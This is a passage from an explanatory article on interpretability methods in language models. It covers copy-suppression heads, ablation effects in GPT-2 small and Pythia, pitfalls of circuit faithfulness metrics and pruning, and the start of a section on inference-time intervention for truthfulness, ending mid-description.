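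McDougall and colleagues checked the steps against the weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the ten that head 10.7 lowers most when it attends to that token. For 95.7% of them, a prediction of the token makes the head attend more strongly to an earlier copy of it than to any other token. Both figures describe an idealised setting in which the head receives one token's vector at a time. The researchers found that real inputs also contain other information that affects the head's attention.

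To estimate how much of the head's work this explains, they removed everything it does except copy suppression. The modified head could respond only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and could only lower the logits of those same tokens. They then measured how far the model's output probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. The share explained is

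1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept / divergence with the whole head ablated)

and it came to 76.9%. As with the faithfulness measure for circuits, an improvement in the model's predictions would count against the explanation.

The figure also depends on the measure used. Copy suppression explains 82% of what the head does when measured by the average effect on loss, but 45% when measured by the size of the change in loss on each token, whether up or down. The procedure is also fairly lenient, since parts of it recover more than half of the effect of many other heads that aren't known to suppress copying. Head 10.7 still scored higher than any other head the team tried. A stricter version, which computed the head's attention only from the tokens the model was currently predicting, recovered 25%, or 61% once the researchers let it treat related words as one and fitted corrections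 for each token. Copy suppression is probably the head's main function, but the 76.9% shouldn't be read as a precise measure of how much of the head researchers understand.

### Why removal helps on names and hurts on ordinary text

McDougall and colleagues found that removing head 10.7 from GPT-2 small raises the loss on ordinary text, so the head is not simply harmful. They also found that the head's direct effect makes the model better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities are closer to how often it is right. The head reduces the model's overconfidence, which most other heads increase.

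One head can help overall and still look harmful on a narrow task. Suppose a model must choose between repeating an earlier word and using a new one, and repetition is right 70% of the time. A model that always gives repetition a probability of 95% has an average loss of 0.93. If a head lowers that probability to 70%, the average loss falls to 0.61. But on the cases where repetition is right, the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.36 and the logit difference drops from 2.9 to 0.8. A researcher who tested the model only on those cases would find that removing the head improves both measures. The naming task is a test of this kind, because the name the name movers copy is almost always the right one.

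Head 10.7 lowers the loss overall, but it raises the loss on nearly as many tokens as it lowers it, so calling the head helpful without qualification would be equally wrong. Most heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. For almost any of these heads, then, a researcher could assemble prompts on which removing it improves the score. A gain on one narrow task is therefore weak evidence that a head harms the model, especially if the researcher found the head by searching for gains on that task.

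It is also uncertain whether head 10.7 formed to improve calibration. McDougall and colleagues say it may instead have formed to correct crude copying by earlier heads, or to cancel a tendency to repeat the current word, which arises in models that use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output. They think the better calibration may be incidental.

Attention heads that perform the same operation can either help or hurt a model's performance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes two copy suppression heads in Pythia-160M, both of which suppress names that appear earlier in the sentence. Head 9.5 suppresses the right name, which makes the model worse at the naming task, while head 8.9 suppresses the repeated name, which makes it better. An ablation study would therefore list head 9.5 as harmful and head 8.9 as helpful.

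### How the gain depends on the name movers

If the negative name movers perform copy suppression, they respond to a name that other heads are already promoting, so removing them should help a lot while the name movers are active and much less once the name movers are gone. The theory of harmful heads does not predict this difference, since a head that added a fixed bias against the right answer would do the same damage whether or not the name movers were active.

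McDougall and colleagues tested the first link by replacing only the input that the negative name movers receive from the name movers with activations from a sentence with three unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to the right name and to the first mention of the wrong one, with an average difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, removed the groups separately and together and measured the effect on the answer. The experiment used 128 pairs of names in eight versions of the sentence, with both mean and zero ablation. The zero-ablation figure for the name movers alone and the sums in the last row follow from the other values Erramilli reports.

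| Heads removed | Change in logit difference, mean ablation | Change in logit difference, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | −0.304 | +0.115 |
| Two negative name movers | +2.270 | +2.335 |
| All five | +0.136 | +0.769 |
| Sum of the two separate effects | +1.966 | +2.450 |

Under mean ablation, removing the negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.270 when the name movers were intact, but by only 0.440 (from −0.304 to +0.136) when the name movers had already been removed. About four-fifths of the gain therefore depended on the name movers. A ceiling on the score can't explain this, because removing the name movers had slightly lowered the logit difference, leaving at least as much room for improvement.

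The same figures explain why the name movers seem dispensable. Removing them lowers performance by 0.304 when the negative heads are in place and by 2.134, seven times as much, when the negative heads are already gone. In the intact model, removing the name movers takes away support for the right name but also most of the suppression which that support had triggered, so the two changes nearly cancel. The sign of the small net effect depends on details such as the prompts and the type of ablation, which is probably why Wang and colleagues saw a small loss and Bayat Makou and colleagues a small gain.

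Erramilli also checked whether this dependence helps predict the effects of interventions that were not used to fit the model. The data came from 239 combinations of removed heads. A model that gave each group a separate effect explained 75.2% of the variance in the held-out combinations. Adding a single term for the interaction between name movers and negative name movers raised this to 88.7%, while adding one for the interaction between name movers and backups raised it only to 77.4%. The test used one sentence template. It also treated each group of heads as a unit, so it doesn't show which individual heads interact. But in the direct measurements, the interaction between name movers and negative name movers was the largest of the three in all eight versions of the sentence, under both types of ablation.

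### Whether the backup heads switch on

The backups also behave differently when the name movers are removed. On one template, Erramilli found that removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463 and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350. Removing both lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the sum of the separate reductions.

According to McDougall and colleagues, when a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend more to that name and the backup heads attend less. After the name movers are ablated, the negative heads suppress the right name less and the backups promote it more. The researchers added up the resulting increases in every later head's contribution, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total. So a good part of the apparent compensation by other heads comes from these two heads suppressing the right name less.

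Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that even the rest involves no switching on. They point out that an ablation tests a component at only one setting, so it can't distinguish a backup that activates when something fails from one that always responds in proportion to its input. They therefore varied the strength of the upstream signal gradually. On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal signal, λ = 0 carries no information about which answer is right, and λ = −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They found that the contribution of a typical later component to the right answer follows a straight line:

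contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If γ is negative, the component opposes the signal in the intact model, and weakening the signal reduces that opposition. With own = 1 and γ = −3, for example, a component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 when the signal carries no information. An ablation would show a harmful component becoming a helpful backup, even though the component follows the same rule in both cases.

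Most of the evidence comes from four larger models that judge whether statements are true. The researchers fitted lines to the responses at three strengths, and these lines predicted the responses at two strengths in between with a median error of 9% of each component's range. On the naming task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven opposed the signal. The other three did not follow a line, so proportional response may not fully explain how the heads behave. The result also holds only for signals within the normal range, because the response levels off beyond it.

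This weakens a common defence of ablation results, which is that a component must have been interfering if performance improves when it is removed. In a network where many components counteract one another, the measured effect combines the component's own contribution with the reaction of the downstream components that had been counteracting it, so researchers can't infer either one from the sign of the total.

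### Half-trained models that choose the wrong name

Calling any head in GPT-2 small harmful is a little strained, because the model gets the naming task right. The claim is more natural for a model that gets the task wrong. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied such a case in the Pythia family, whose developers published copies of each model saved throughout training. They examined the official models with about 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, and a second 160-million-weight model that was trained separately and saved more often.

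Early in training, all the models go through a period in which they favour the repeated name. The official 160-million-parameter model is at its worst after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, when it scores the right name above the repeated one on only 31.7% of prompts, with an average logit difference of −0.753. Its loss on ordinary text falls throughout this period, so the model isn't getting worse in general. The dip also occurred in all nine additional training runs checked, which differed in random seed, data order or starting weights. However, it concerns only the ranking of the two names. On almost 99% of prompts at the low point, the model's top prediction is neither name.

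### Patched content and random noise

Dahiya and Blondin first intervened on the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name, in three of the model's 12 layers. In a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives a drink, they replaced the activation at the second "John" with one from a sentence in which Alice gives the drink. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.200, so the model favoured the right name on average.

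The researchers also replaced the activation at the second "John" with random noise of equal norm (the same overall size), and the logit difference rose by 0.920, which is 97% of the gain from the patch. Noise holds no information about Alice or about who has been mentioned, so the improvement came from disrupting the original activation, and the content of the patch added almost nothing. One explanation based on that content is that the activation may record that John has appeared twice, and the patch may help by supplying a record in which nobody has. The likelihood ratio for any such explanation is close to 1, because noise without that content produced nearly the same gain.

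The experiment does show that the position of the noise matters. Noise at the first mention of the repeated name raised the logit difference by 2.152, while noise at the right name lowered it by 3.536 and noise at the word after the first mention lowered it by 0.815. Noise at the first mention probably helps by destroying the information from which later heads would copy the wrong name. It still raises the logit difference by 2.079 in the fully trained model, although that model already answers well. Noise at the second mention helps the half-trained model but lowers the fully trained model's logit difference by 4.126, because the fully trained model relies on the information it stores there.

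Dahiya and Blondin then tested a more specific account of what the half-trained model stores at the second mention. They found a direction in the activations that separates repeated names from names appearing for the first time, so the information is present. If it caused the wrong answers, subtracting it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 23.0% as they subtracted more of it, while subtracting random directions made almost no difference. The explanation failed this test even though it fitted both the activations and the earlier gain.

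### Choosing heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another

To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers next replaced each head's output in turn and kept the heads whose replacement improved two measures: the probability of the right name and its margin over both the repeated name and an unrelated third name. In the official 160-million-weight model, 21 of the 144 heads met this criterion.

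Passing that filter is weak evidence that a head matters. If no head mattered and each replacement were equally likely to raise or lower each measure, about 36 of the 144 heads would pass by chance, and more if the two measures tended to move together. A gain measured on the prompts used to pick the heads would therefore be partly due to chance. To avoid this, Dahiya and Blondin ranked the remaining heads on a second set of prompts, fixed the selection, and then measured the effect on prompts whose names and sentence templates had not been used to choose the heads.

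They replaced each head's output with a fixed "control mean", the head's average output over many sentences in which no name repeats, with both orders of the names included. They used an average because an activation from another sentence might carry another name, which could itself produce the gain. They computed these averages on a further group of prompts, which shared neither names nor templates with the ones used for the final measurement.

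Replacing the selected heads with their control means raised the logit difference at each of the four models' low points. The first column of figures in the table gives these gains with 95% intervals. The last two columns are for the name-swap test described later.

| Model at its low point | Change in logit difference with control means | Name swap: logit of the repeated name | Name swap: logit of the substituted name |
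|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights, trained separately | +0.180 (0.004 to 0.362) | −0.478 | +0.550 |
| 160 million weights, official | +0.804 (0.529 to 1.132) | −2.025 | +2.257 |
| 410 million weights | +0.285 (0.179 to 0.388) | −0.732 | +0.754 |
| 1 billion weights | +0.381 (0.165 to 0.640) | −0.364 | +0.417 |

The intervals account for the similarity between sentences from the same template, but they rest on only three or four templates per model, and the lowest interval is only just above zero. On the stricter measure, which also requires the right name to gain relative to an unrelated third name, all four estimates are positive, but two of the intervals include zero.

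The researchers also tested whether removing similar heads would help as much. For each selected head, they found others in the same layer with similar attention to the names, similar output size and a similar direct effect on the repeated name, among other properties. From these they built 200 matched sets. In the official 160-million-weight model, removing the selected heads gave a gain of 1.092 on the prompts used for this comparison, while removing the best matched set gave 0.056. In the separately trained model, the gains were nearly equal, at 0.319 for the selected heads and 0.316 for the best matched set.

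The comparison is a weaker test than it looks. Dahiya and Blondin selected heads whose replacement improved the score, so those heads had an advantage even on fresh prompts. The control shows that not all heads with this general profile are harmful at this stage of training, but it doesn't explain why the selected ones are.

Dahiya and Blondin make the same point about the replacement experiment as a whole. It shows that the selected heads push the half-trained model towards the wrong name, but not that they do so by copying the name. The heads might instead raise the score of whichever name occurs twice, or raise the wrong name's score for some less specific reason. Replacing their output with an average would produce the same gain in all three cases.

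### Swapping the name at its source

To separate these possibilities, Dahiya and Blondin changed which name the heads read and checked whether the heads' output changed with it. The value vector is the information that an attention head carries from a position. The researchers replaced only the value vectors that the selected heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, using vectors from a sentence with a different name there and the original name at the second mention. They left the prompt and everything the other heads read unchanged.

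If the heads copy names, they should now raise the substituted name's logit instead of the original's. If they only raise the logit of whichever name repeats, the substituted name should not benefit, because the prompt still repeats the original. In every model, the original name's logit fell and the substituted name's logit rose by a similar amount (last two columns of the table). In the official 160-million-weight model, the original name's logit fell by 2.025 and the substituted name's rose by 2.257.

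The right name's margin over the repeated name and an unrelated third name also improved, by 0.412 in the separately trained model, 0.972 in the official one of the same size, 0.596 at 410 million weights and 0.212 at 1 billion. All four intervals lie above zero. These gains are the least informative part of the experiment, because disrupting the heads could also have improved the margin by lowering the repeated name's score, as noise did at the second mention. It is much harder to see how disruption could raise the score of one particular name that the researchers had chosen in advance. Of the proposed accounts of the heads, only copying predicts that rise.

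The swap test is also limited because it treats the selected heads as a group, so some of them may do something else. Any head that copies names would pass it, including one whose copying does no harm. The case therefore needs both experiments. The swap shows what the heads carry, and the control means show that their output hurts the model's choice. The researchers also examined the five heads that most strongly favoured the repeated name in each official model. Four of the five looked like copying heads in the smallest model, and all five did in the two larger ones, based on their attention and output weights.

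### A repair from later in training

In each of the fully trained Pythia models, a head that develops later helps to prevent the mistake, but it isn't solely responsible. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced its output with an average, the smallest model still favoured the right name on 78% of prompts, the middle one on 90% and the largest on 99%. In the 160-million-weight model, this head is 8.9, the helpful copy suppression head mentioned earlier. At the low point, it directs less than 1% of its attention from the final position to the second mention of the repeated name and has almost no effect. By the end of training, it directs 93% there and strongly lowers that name's logit.

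When Dahiya and Blondin copied this head's trained weights into the half-trained model, the logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849 and accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. Copying in the trained weights of eight other randomly chosen heads made the half-trained model slightly worse, so importing trained weights does not help in general. Amplifying the half-trained head's output by a factor of 16 raised the logit difference only to −0.535, so the half-trained head was not just a weaker version of the trained one.

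The transplant gives a gain of 1.602, twice the gain from replacing the 21 copying heads. This is good evidence about what head 8.9 has learned by the end of training. It would be false as an explanation of how the half-trained model chooses names, because that model had no working suppression head.

The copying heads also change during training. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the same set with control means at later stages, the gain was much smaller and no longer consistently positive. In a related test on the official 160-million-parameter model, the heads that had once pushed it towards the wrong name eventually helped it choose the right one.

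## Pruned circuits that score better than the full model

The naming-task studies removed a few attention heads and left the rest of the model running. Researchers who think they have found a whole circuit usually do the reverse, ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the performance remains. Sometimes the circuit alone scores higher than the full model.

A pruned circuit can score better than the full model without being the mechanism the full model uses. The removed components may be part of how the model works. If an algorithm chose the circuit for its score, the full model may never have contained the circuit's mechanism.

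### The faithfulness ratio

In symbols, the standard faithfulness measure compares the performance m (often the logit difference) of the circuit C with that of the full network N, both relative to the network with everything ablated, written ∅:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

The ideal value is 1, and a circuit that does no better than the fully ablated network scores 0.

Suppose a model has a logit difference of 0.5 with everything ablated. Some heads add 4 to this, and others, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, subtract 1.5, so the full model scores 3. If the contributions simply add up, a circuit made only of the helpful heads scores 4.5, and

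f = (4.5 − 0.5) / (3 − 0.5) = 1.6

The extra 60% comes entirely from leaving out heads that help to determine the model's actual output.

A ratio of exactly 1 doesn't guarantee that a circuit includes every important component either. A circuit that omits both the harmful heads and helpful heads worth 1.5 scores 3, the same as the full model, because the two omissions cancel. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, warn that a circuit can stay close to the full model's performance while missing important components, including ones that lower performance.

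Ratios far from 1 occur in practice. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes circuits in Pythia-70m for sentences that are easy to misparse. For one type of sentence f was 0.20, and for another it was 3.48, so the second circuit moved the logit difference about three and a half times as far from the ablated baseline as the full model did. Neither circuit explains the model well, although only the low score looks like a failure. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports its ratios without clipping them to the range from 0 to 1, because clipping would misstate roughly an eighth of them.

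### How the choice of ablation moves the score

Researchers noticed early on that the score depends on the scoring method as well as the circuit. Wang and colleagues reported that their naming circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, using a simpler ratio that doesn't subtract m(∅). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the same circuit with small changes to the method.

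Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads, replacing their outputs with averages at each position where the circuit did not use them. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections between heads instead, the score rose substantially. Ablating at every position lowered the score, as did resampling instead of averaging, though the effect of resampling was statistically clear only for whole heads. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which ablated specific connections at specific positions, gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues think such a score would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

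The score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they divided first. On a few single prompts, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the full model's logit difference, which can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits. A circuit that looks faithful on average may therefore overshoot the full model on some prompts and undershoot it on others.

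There is often no neutral way to ablate. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that a compiler built from a program, so its true algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces that information with an identical copy, so the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, which makes the connection essential. The two methods lead to different circuits because they set different tasks, and only under zero ablation does the circuit have to supply the positional information itself.

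Researchers must also choose which connections to keep. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that most studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit. This can inflate the score, because the components may work through connections that the circuit was not supposed to include. On the naming circuit, however, removing these extra connections raised the score, perhaps because they hurt performance more than they helped. It is therefore hard to predict whether keeping them will raise or lower a circuit's score.

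### Performance and closeness as separate measures

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for comparing methods that find circuits. It argues that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different goals. One is to find components that help the model do the task. The other is to find every component that affects the task, whether it helps or hurts. Some studies mix the two, for instance by searching for all influential components and then scoring the resulting circuit by how well it does the task.

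The benchmark therefore replaces the single ratio with two measures. Both apply to a discovery method, which supplies a circuit Cₖ at each size k, where k is the share of the model's connections that the circuit may keep:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, and zero is best. Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and join the points with straight lines. Using many sizes means a method can't score best just because of a lucky choice of circuit size.

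Take two invented methods, measured at five sizes to keep the sums short.

| Share of connections kept | f for method A | f for method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **CPR** | 0.80 | 1.125 |
| **CMD** | 0.20 | 0.375 |

The CPR of method A comes from averaging the values at the two ends of each quarter, adding the averages, and multiplying by the width of a quarter: 0.25 × (0.4 + 0.85 + 0.95 + 1.0) = 0.80. The CMD comes from the same calculation on the distances from 1. Someone who wanted a small network that does the task well would choose method B, because its circuits perform better. Method A would be more useful for learning how the original network does the task, since its circuits behave more like that network.

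The two measures are closely related:

CMD = 1 − CPR + 2 × (area of the curve above 1)

For method B the area above 1 is 0.25, and 1 − 1.125 + 0.5 = 0.375. The last term is zero unless some circuit outperforms the full model, so a researcher's choice between the two measures can change how methods rank only in that case.

Mueller and colleagues regard both goals as legitimate. They suggest CPR for studying the components that promote a behaviour, and CMD for explaining the full algorithm, including cases where the behaviour is undesirable. That seems right, but a high CPR then supports only the claim that the circuit's components promote the behaviour. CMD also has a weakness, because it relies on f, which compares average scores, so opposite errors can cancel out. A circuit that is far too confident on half the prompts and not nearly confident enough on the rest can have an f of 1.

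### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A stricter score compares the full set of output probabilities for each prompt, so that opposite errors can't cancel. Geng and colleagues used such a score, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in the comparison of equal-sized circuits described earlier. They also asked whether the score identifies the right circuit among those that automated methods produce.

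They ran four discovery methods on GPT-2 small and one smaller language model. EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, ACDC removes connections one at a time and checks the effect, and Edge-SP trains a mask that switches connections on and off. The four tasks were the naming task, the task with spans of years, completing the documentation of a Python function, and forming acronyms. They ran each method 30 times per task with different random seeds, and every circuit had to be the same size as the one earlier researchers had published for that task. Matching the size matters because a larger circuit would tend to preserve more behaviour.

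Geng and colleagues then compared pairs of circuits found by the same method for the same task. They counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 new prompts, including the model's mistakes. For the task about years, they instead counted how often the circuit chose a later year. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better score does worse on this count.

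| Discovery method | Pairs misranked under resampling | Average loss from following the score |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The losses, averaged over the misranked pairs, are small. Many of these circuits agree with the model almost equally often, and two circuits of equal quality will often swap ranks from one set of prompts to the next, so some of the reversals are probably sampling noise. Over all four methods together, the score misranked 18.0% of pairs under resampling, but 27.6% under mean ablation and 41.2% under zero ablation.

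The errors were much larger when the researchers randomly edited known circuits. They used small transformers built to contain a specified circuit and had a program swap some of its connections for others. In one of these models, zero ablation misranked 71.7% of the pairs made up of the known circuit and an altered one. In the misranked pairs, the higher-ranked circuit reproduced on average 61 percentage points fewer of the model's answers than the other.

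Penalising circuits for outperforming the model doesn't solve this. The logit difference keeps rising as the margin grows, while the divergence counts any departure from the model as an error, including better performance. Yet on the discovered circuits under resampling, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs, slightly fewer than the divergence. Sometimes both scores, and a third based on probabilities, ranked the worse circuit higher.

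Geng and colleagues blame context distortion, the unfamiliar inputs that ablation gives to the components left in a circuit. They tested this on 100 pairs in which the better circuit led by at least half a point but the score ranked it lower on two separate sets of prompts. Without changing the circuits, they restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections that the circuits left out. In 96 pairs, at least one such restoration corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used to search for it and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the candidate groups of connections was enough.

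This is good evidence that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit scores higher, but weaker evidence that they are the main cause of misranking, because the researchers tried up to 50 random restorations per pair and needed only one to work. Checking on new prompts rules out restorations that merely suited the first set, but does not show how easily a random change of context would reverse any ranking, right or wrong. The natural control is to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how often it makes the worse circuit score higher. Restored signals may also carry information that the circuit could not have computed alone, as Geng and colleagues point out.

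Geng and colleagues measured agreement with the intact model while resampling everything outside the circuit, so their measure also tests the circuit in an altered context. A circuit that works well with resampled signals may look better than it would with the original ones. A circuit can also give the same answers as the model through a different mechanism. The study therefore shows that common scores disagree with one reasonable test of behaviour, but not which of the competing circuits is the real mechanism.

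### How a mask can create performance

Misranking is an error in choosing between finished circuits, but the search for a circuit can also introduce errors. If a discovery method trains a mask to improve performance, the training may create a computation that the full network didn't carry out.

Suppose an untrained network with four nodes must choose between answers A and B. Each node adds a random amount to the logit of A minus the logit of B.

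| Node | When A is right | When B is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | +2 |
| All four | 0 | 0 |
| Nodes 1 and 3 only | +3 | −3 |

The full network scores the answers equally. With nodes 2 and 4 masked, it gets every case right. The weights are unchanged, and nodes 1 and 3 made the same contributions in the full network, but the full network did not do the task. The correct performance came from the masking, though it would normally come from training.

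With four nodes, this takes a lucky arrangement, but real networks offer far more choice, with more than 10⁵⁷ ways to pick 30 nodes out of 1,000. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which masks over random weights reached good performance on vision tasks. The networks were untrained before the search for a mask began, so the performance must have come from the choice of mask. One reader compared this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the proposal that random networks contain small subnetworks that train unusually well. Drori replied that those subnetworks still have to be trained, whereas the masked ones work without training.

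### Circuits from weight-sparse models

Drori's target was a method for building networks that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then extracted a circuit for each of several simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark.

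1. Every node gets an adjustable number. If the number is positive, the node stays, and otherwise its activation becomes its average over the training data.
2. An optimiser adjusts these numbers to reduce the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node kept.
3. The researchers choose the number of nodes that just reaches a target loss.
4. They rescale and shift the final logits to reduce the loss further, since the pruned network's probabilities are often badly off. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

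Step 2 rewards correct answers and small size, but not agreement with the unpruned model. The researchers also tuned the search settings with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task, and found that the results improved dramatically towards the end. These choices help produce small circuits that perform well, but each can also add performance that the original computation didn't supply.

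Drori trained two-layer versions of these models on short stories and pruned them for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. Most of the original result held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model at the same loss, and the circuits looked interpretable. But four further tests gave reasons to doubt that the circuits described the models.

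The most direct of these tests used a nonsense task. After a sentence opening such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to continue with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Stories don't continue that way, so the model had no reason to learn the rule. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. On the ordinary pronoun task, a circuit of about 10 nodes reached a similar loss. The test estimates how often pruning finds an accurate circuit when the model has no mechanism for the task. High accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence of a mechanism. A circuit much smaller than the nonsense one is better evidence, but one nonsense task gives only a rough idea of how small the circuit must be.

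Drori also compared the same components before and after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attends from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned pronoun circuit, it attends equally to every word. This still works because the only information the circuit still carries comes from nodes that are active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere. Other nodes changed function. One separated questions from statements in the pruned network, but its activation at the end of a sentence in the full model didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. An accurate explanation of this node's role in the pruned network would therefore be wrong about the full model.

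Last, Drori tested how the circuits generalise. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun matches the gender of the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, where a circuit can also succeed by picking the gender opposite to the second name. The full model picked the right pronoun in 89% of these sentences and in 81% of those where both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on this shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low enough loss to count. Many of the resulting circuits used the shortcut and gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched. The score used for pruning didn't separate these circuits from the ones that followed the model's rule.

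### Gains from normalisation

Part of a pruned circuit's performance may come from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size before the network computes the logits. Suppose the full model's stream has size 10 and a component of 3 towards the right answer. Normalisation reduces that component to 0.3. If the pruned circuit's stream has size 1 and a component of only 0.6 towards the right answer, that component is still 0.6 after normalisation. The circuit therefore has twice the full model's effect on the logit with a fifth of the original signal.

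Drori found that pruning shrinks the residual stream before the last normalisation. As a control, Drori reused the full model's normalisation divisors in the pruned network. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so the rescaling had accounted for much of the smaller circuits' performance. But the control didn't reliably produce more faithful circuits. With it, circuits from one sparse model generalised better to sentences with two names of the same gender, while those from another generalised worse.

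### Replies and stricter tests

Drori's experiments differ importantly from the original work in setting masked activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later wrote that averages might have given more faithful ones, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. A commenter on the post praised the work and called the evidence of changed roles very crisp, but was surprised about zero ablation, having generally found the opposite in "our experiments". The commenter may be from the original team, but the comment does not answer the main objection.

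In their own paper, Gao and colleagues concede that mean ablation can push a network outside its normal range of activations, but argue that this should hurt performance much more often than help it, and so is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. That argument is reasonable for a mask chosen without regard to the score. But an optimiser searches for the masks that improve the score, so their rarity does little to prevent inflated results.

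They also checked necessity by removing the circuit and keeping the rest of the model, which ruined performance on the task. This rules out circuits that the full model doesn't use. It doesn't show that the nodes do the same job in the pruned circuit as in the full model, which Drori's comparisons put in doubt. The paper says that the circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter standard under which researchers must be able to swap any values that an explanation treats as equivalent and replace any supposedly irrelevant node with its value on other text.

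Another commenter on Drori's post, who works on breaking networks' weights into simpler parts, suggested a test of the masks. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an adversary then chooses which of the others to ablate to maximize the loss. In the four-node example, the adversary would leave nodes 2 and 4 running, and the apparent mechanism would disappear. The adversary must make one choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise on single prompts.

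The best evidence for the sparse-model circuits comes from predictions about the unpruned network. In one task from Gao and colleagues' paper, the model must close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on its nesting depth. The circuit implies that the model judges depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. If so, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and the error tracked the activation that the explanation had identified. Long lists also caused the error in ordinary dense models of similar ability. If the pruning mask had only combined parts of the network into a circuit that the full model doesn't use, there would have been no reason to expect this error in the full model.

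## Steering the attention heads said to encode truthfulness

Steering adds something to the parts of a model that an explanation identifies, whereas pruning removes the parts it leaves out. Researchers made language models answer questions more truthfully by shifting the outputs of a few dozen attention heads in fixed directions, and suggested that this revealed something about where the models process truth. Later researchers trained edits at randomly chosen heads and often got gains just as large. The original gain is therefore good evidence that steering those heads can change the models' answers, but poor evidence that the models represent truth there.

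### How inference-time intervention works

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of misconceptions. A simple classifier trained on the activations of the language model LLaMA-7B could tell true answers from false ones. Its accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy in answering the questions. The team took this as a sign that the model has information about truth that it doesn't use, and designed a method to close the gap.

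1. They ran the model on 5,918 pairs of a question and an answer, each labelled true or false. They recorded what each of the model's 1,024 attention heads produced at the last token, which is a vector x of 128 numbers.
2. For each head they trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from x alone whether the answer is true. They tested the probes on pairs held back from training. Many heads gave results no better than chance, but the best one, in layer 14, reached 83.3%.
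3. They kept the K heads with the most accurate probes. For each one they found the direction θ from its average activation on false answers to its average on true answers, and the standard deviation σ of its activations along that direction.
4. While the model wrote an answer, they shifted the output of each chosen head at every token:

new output = x + ασθ

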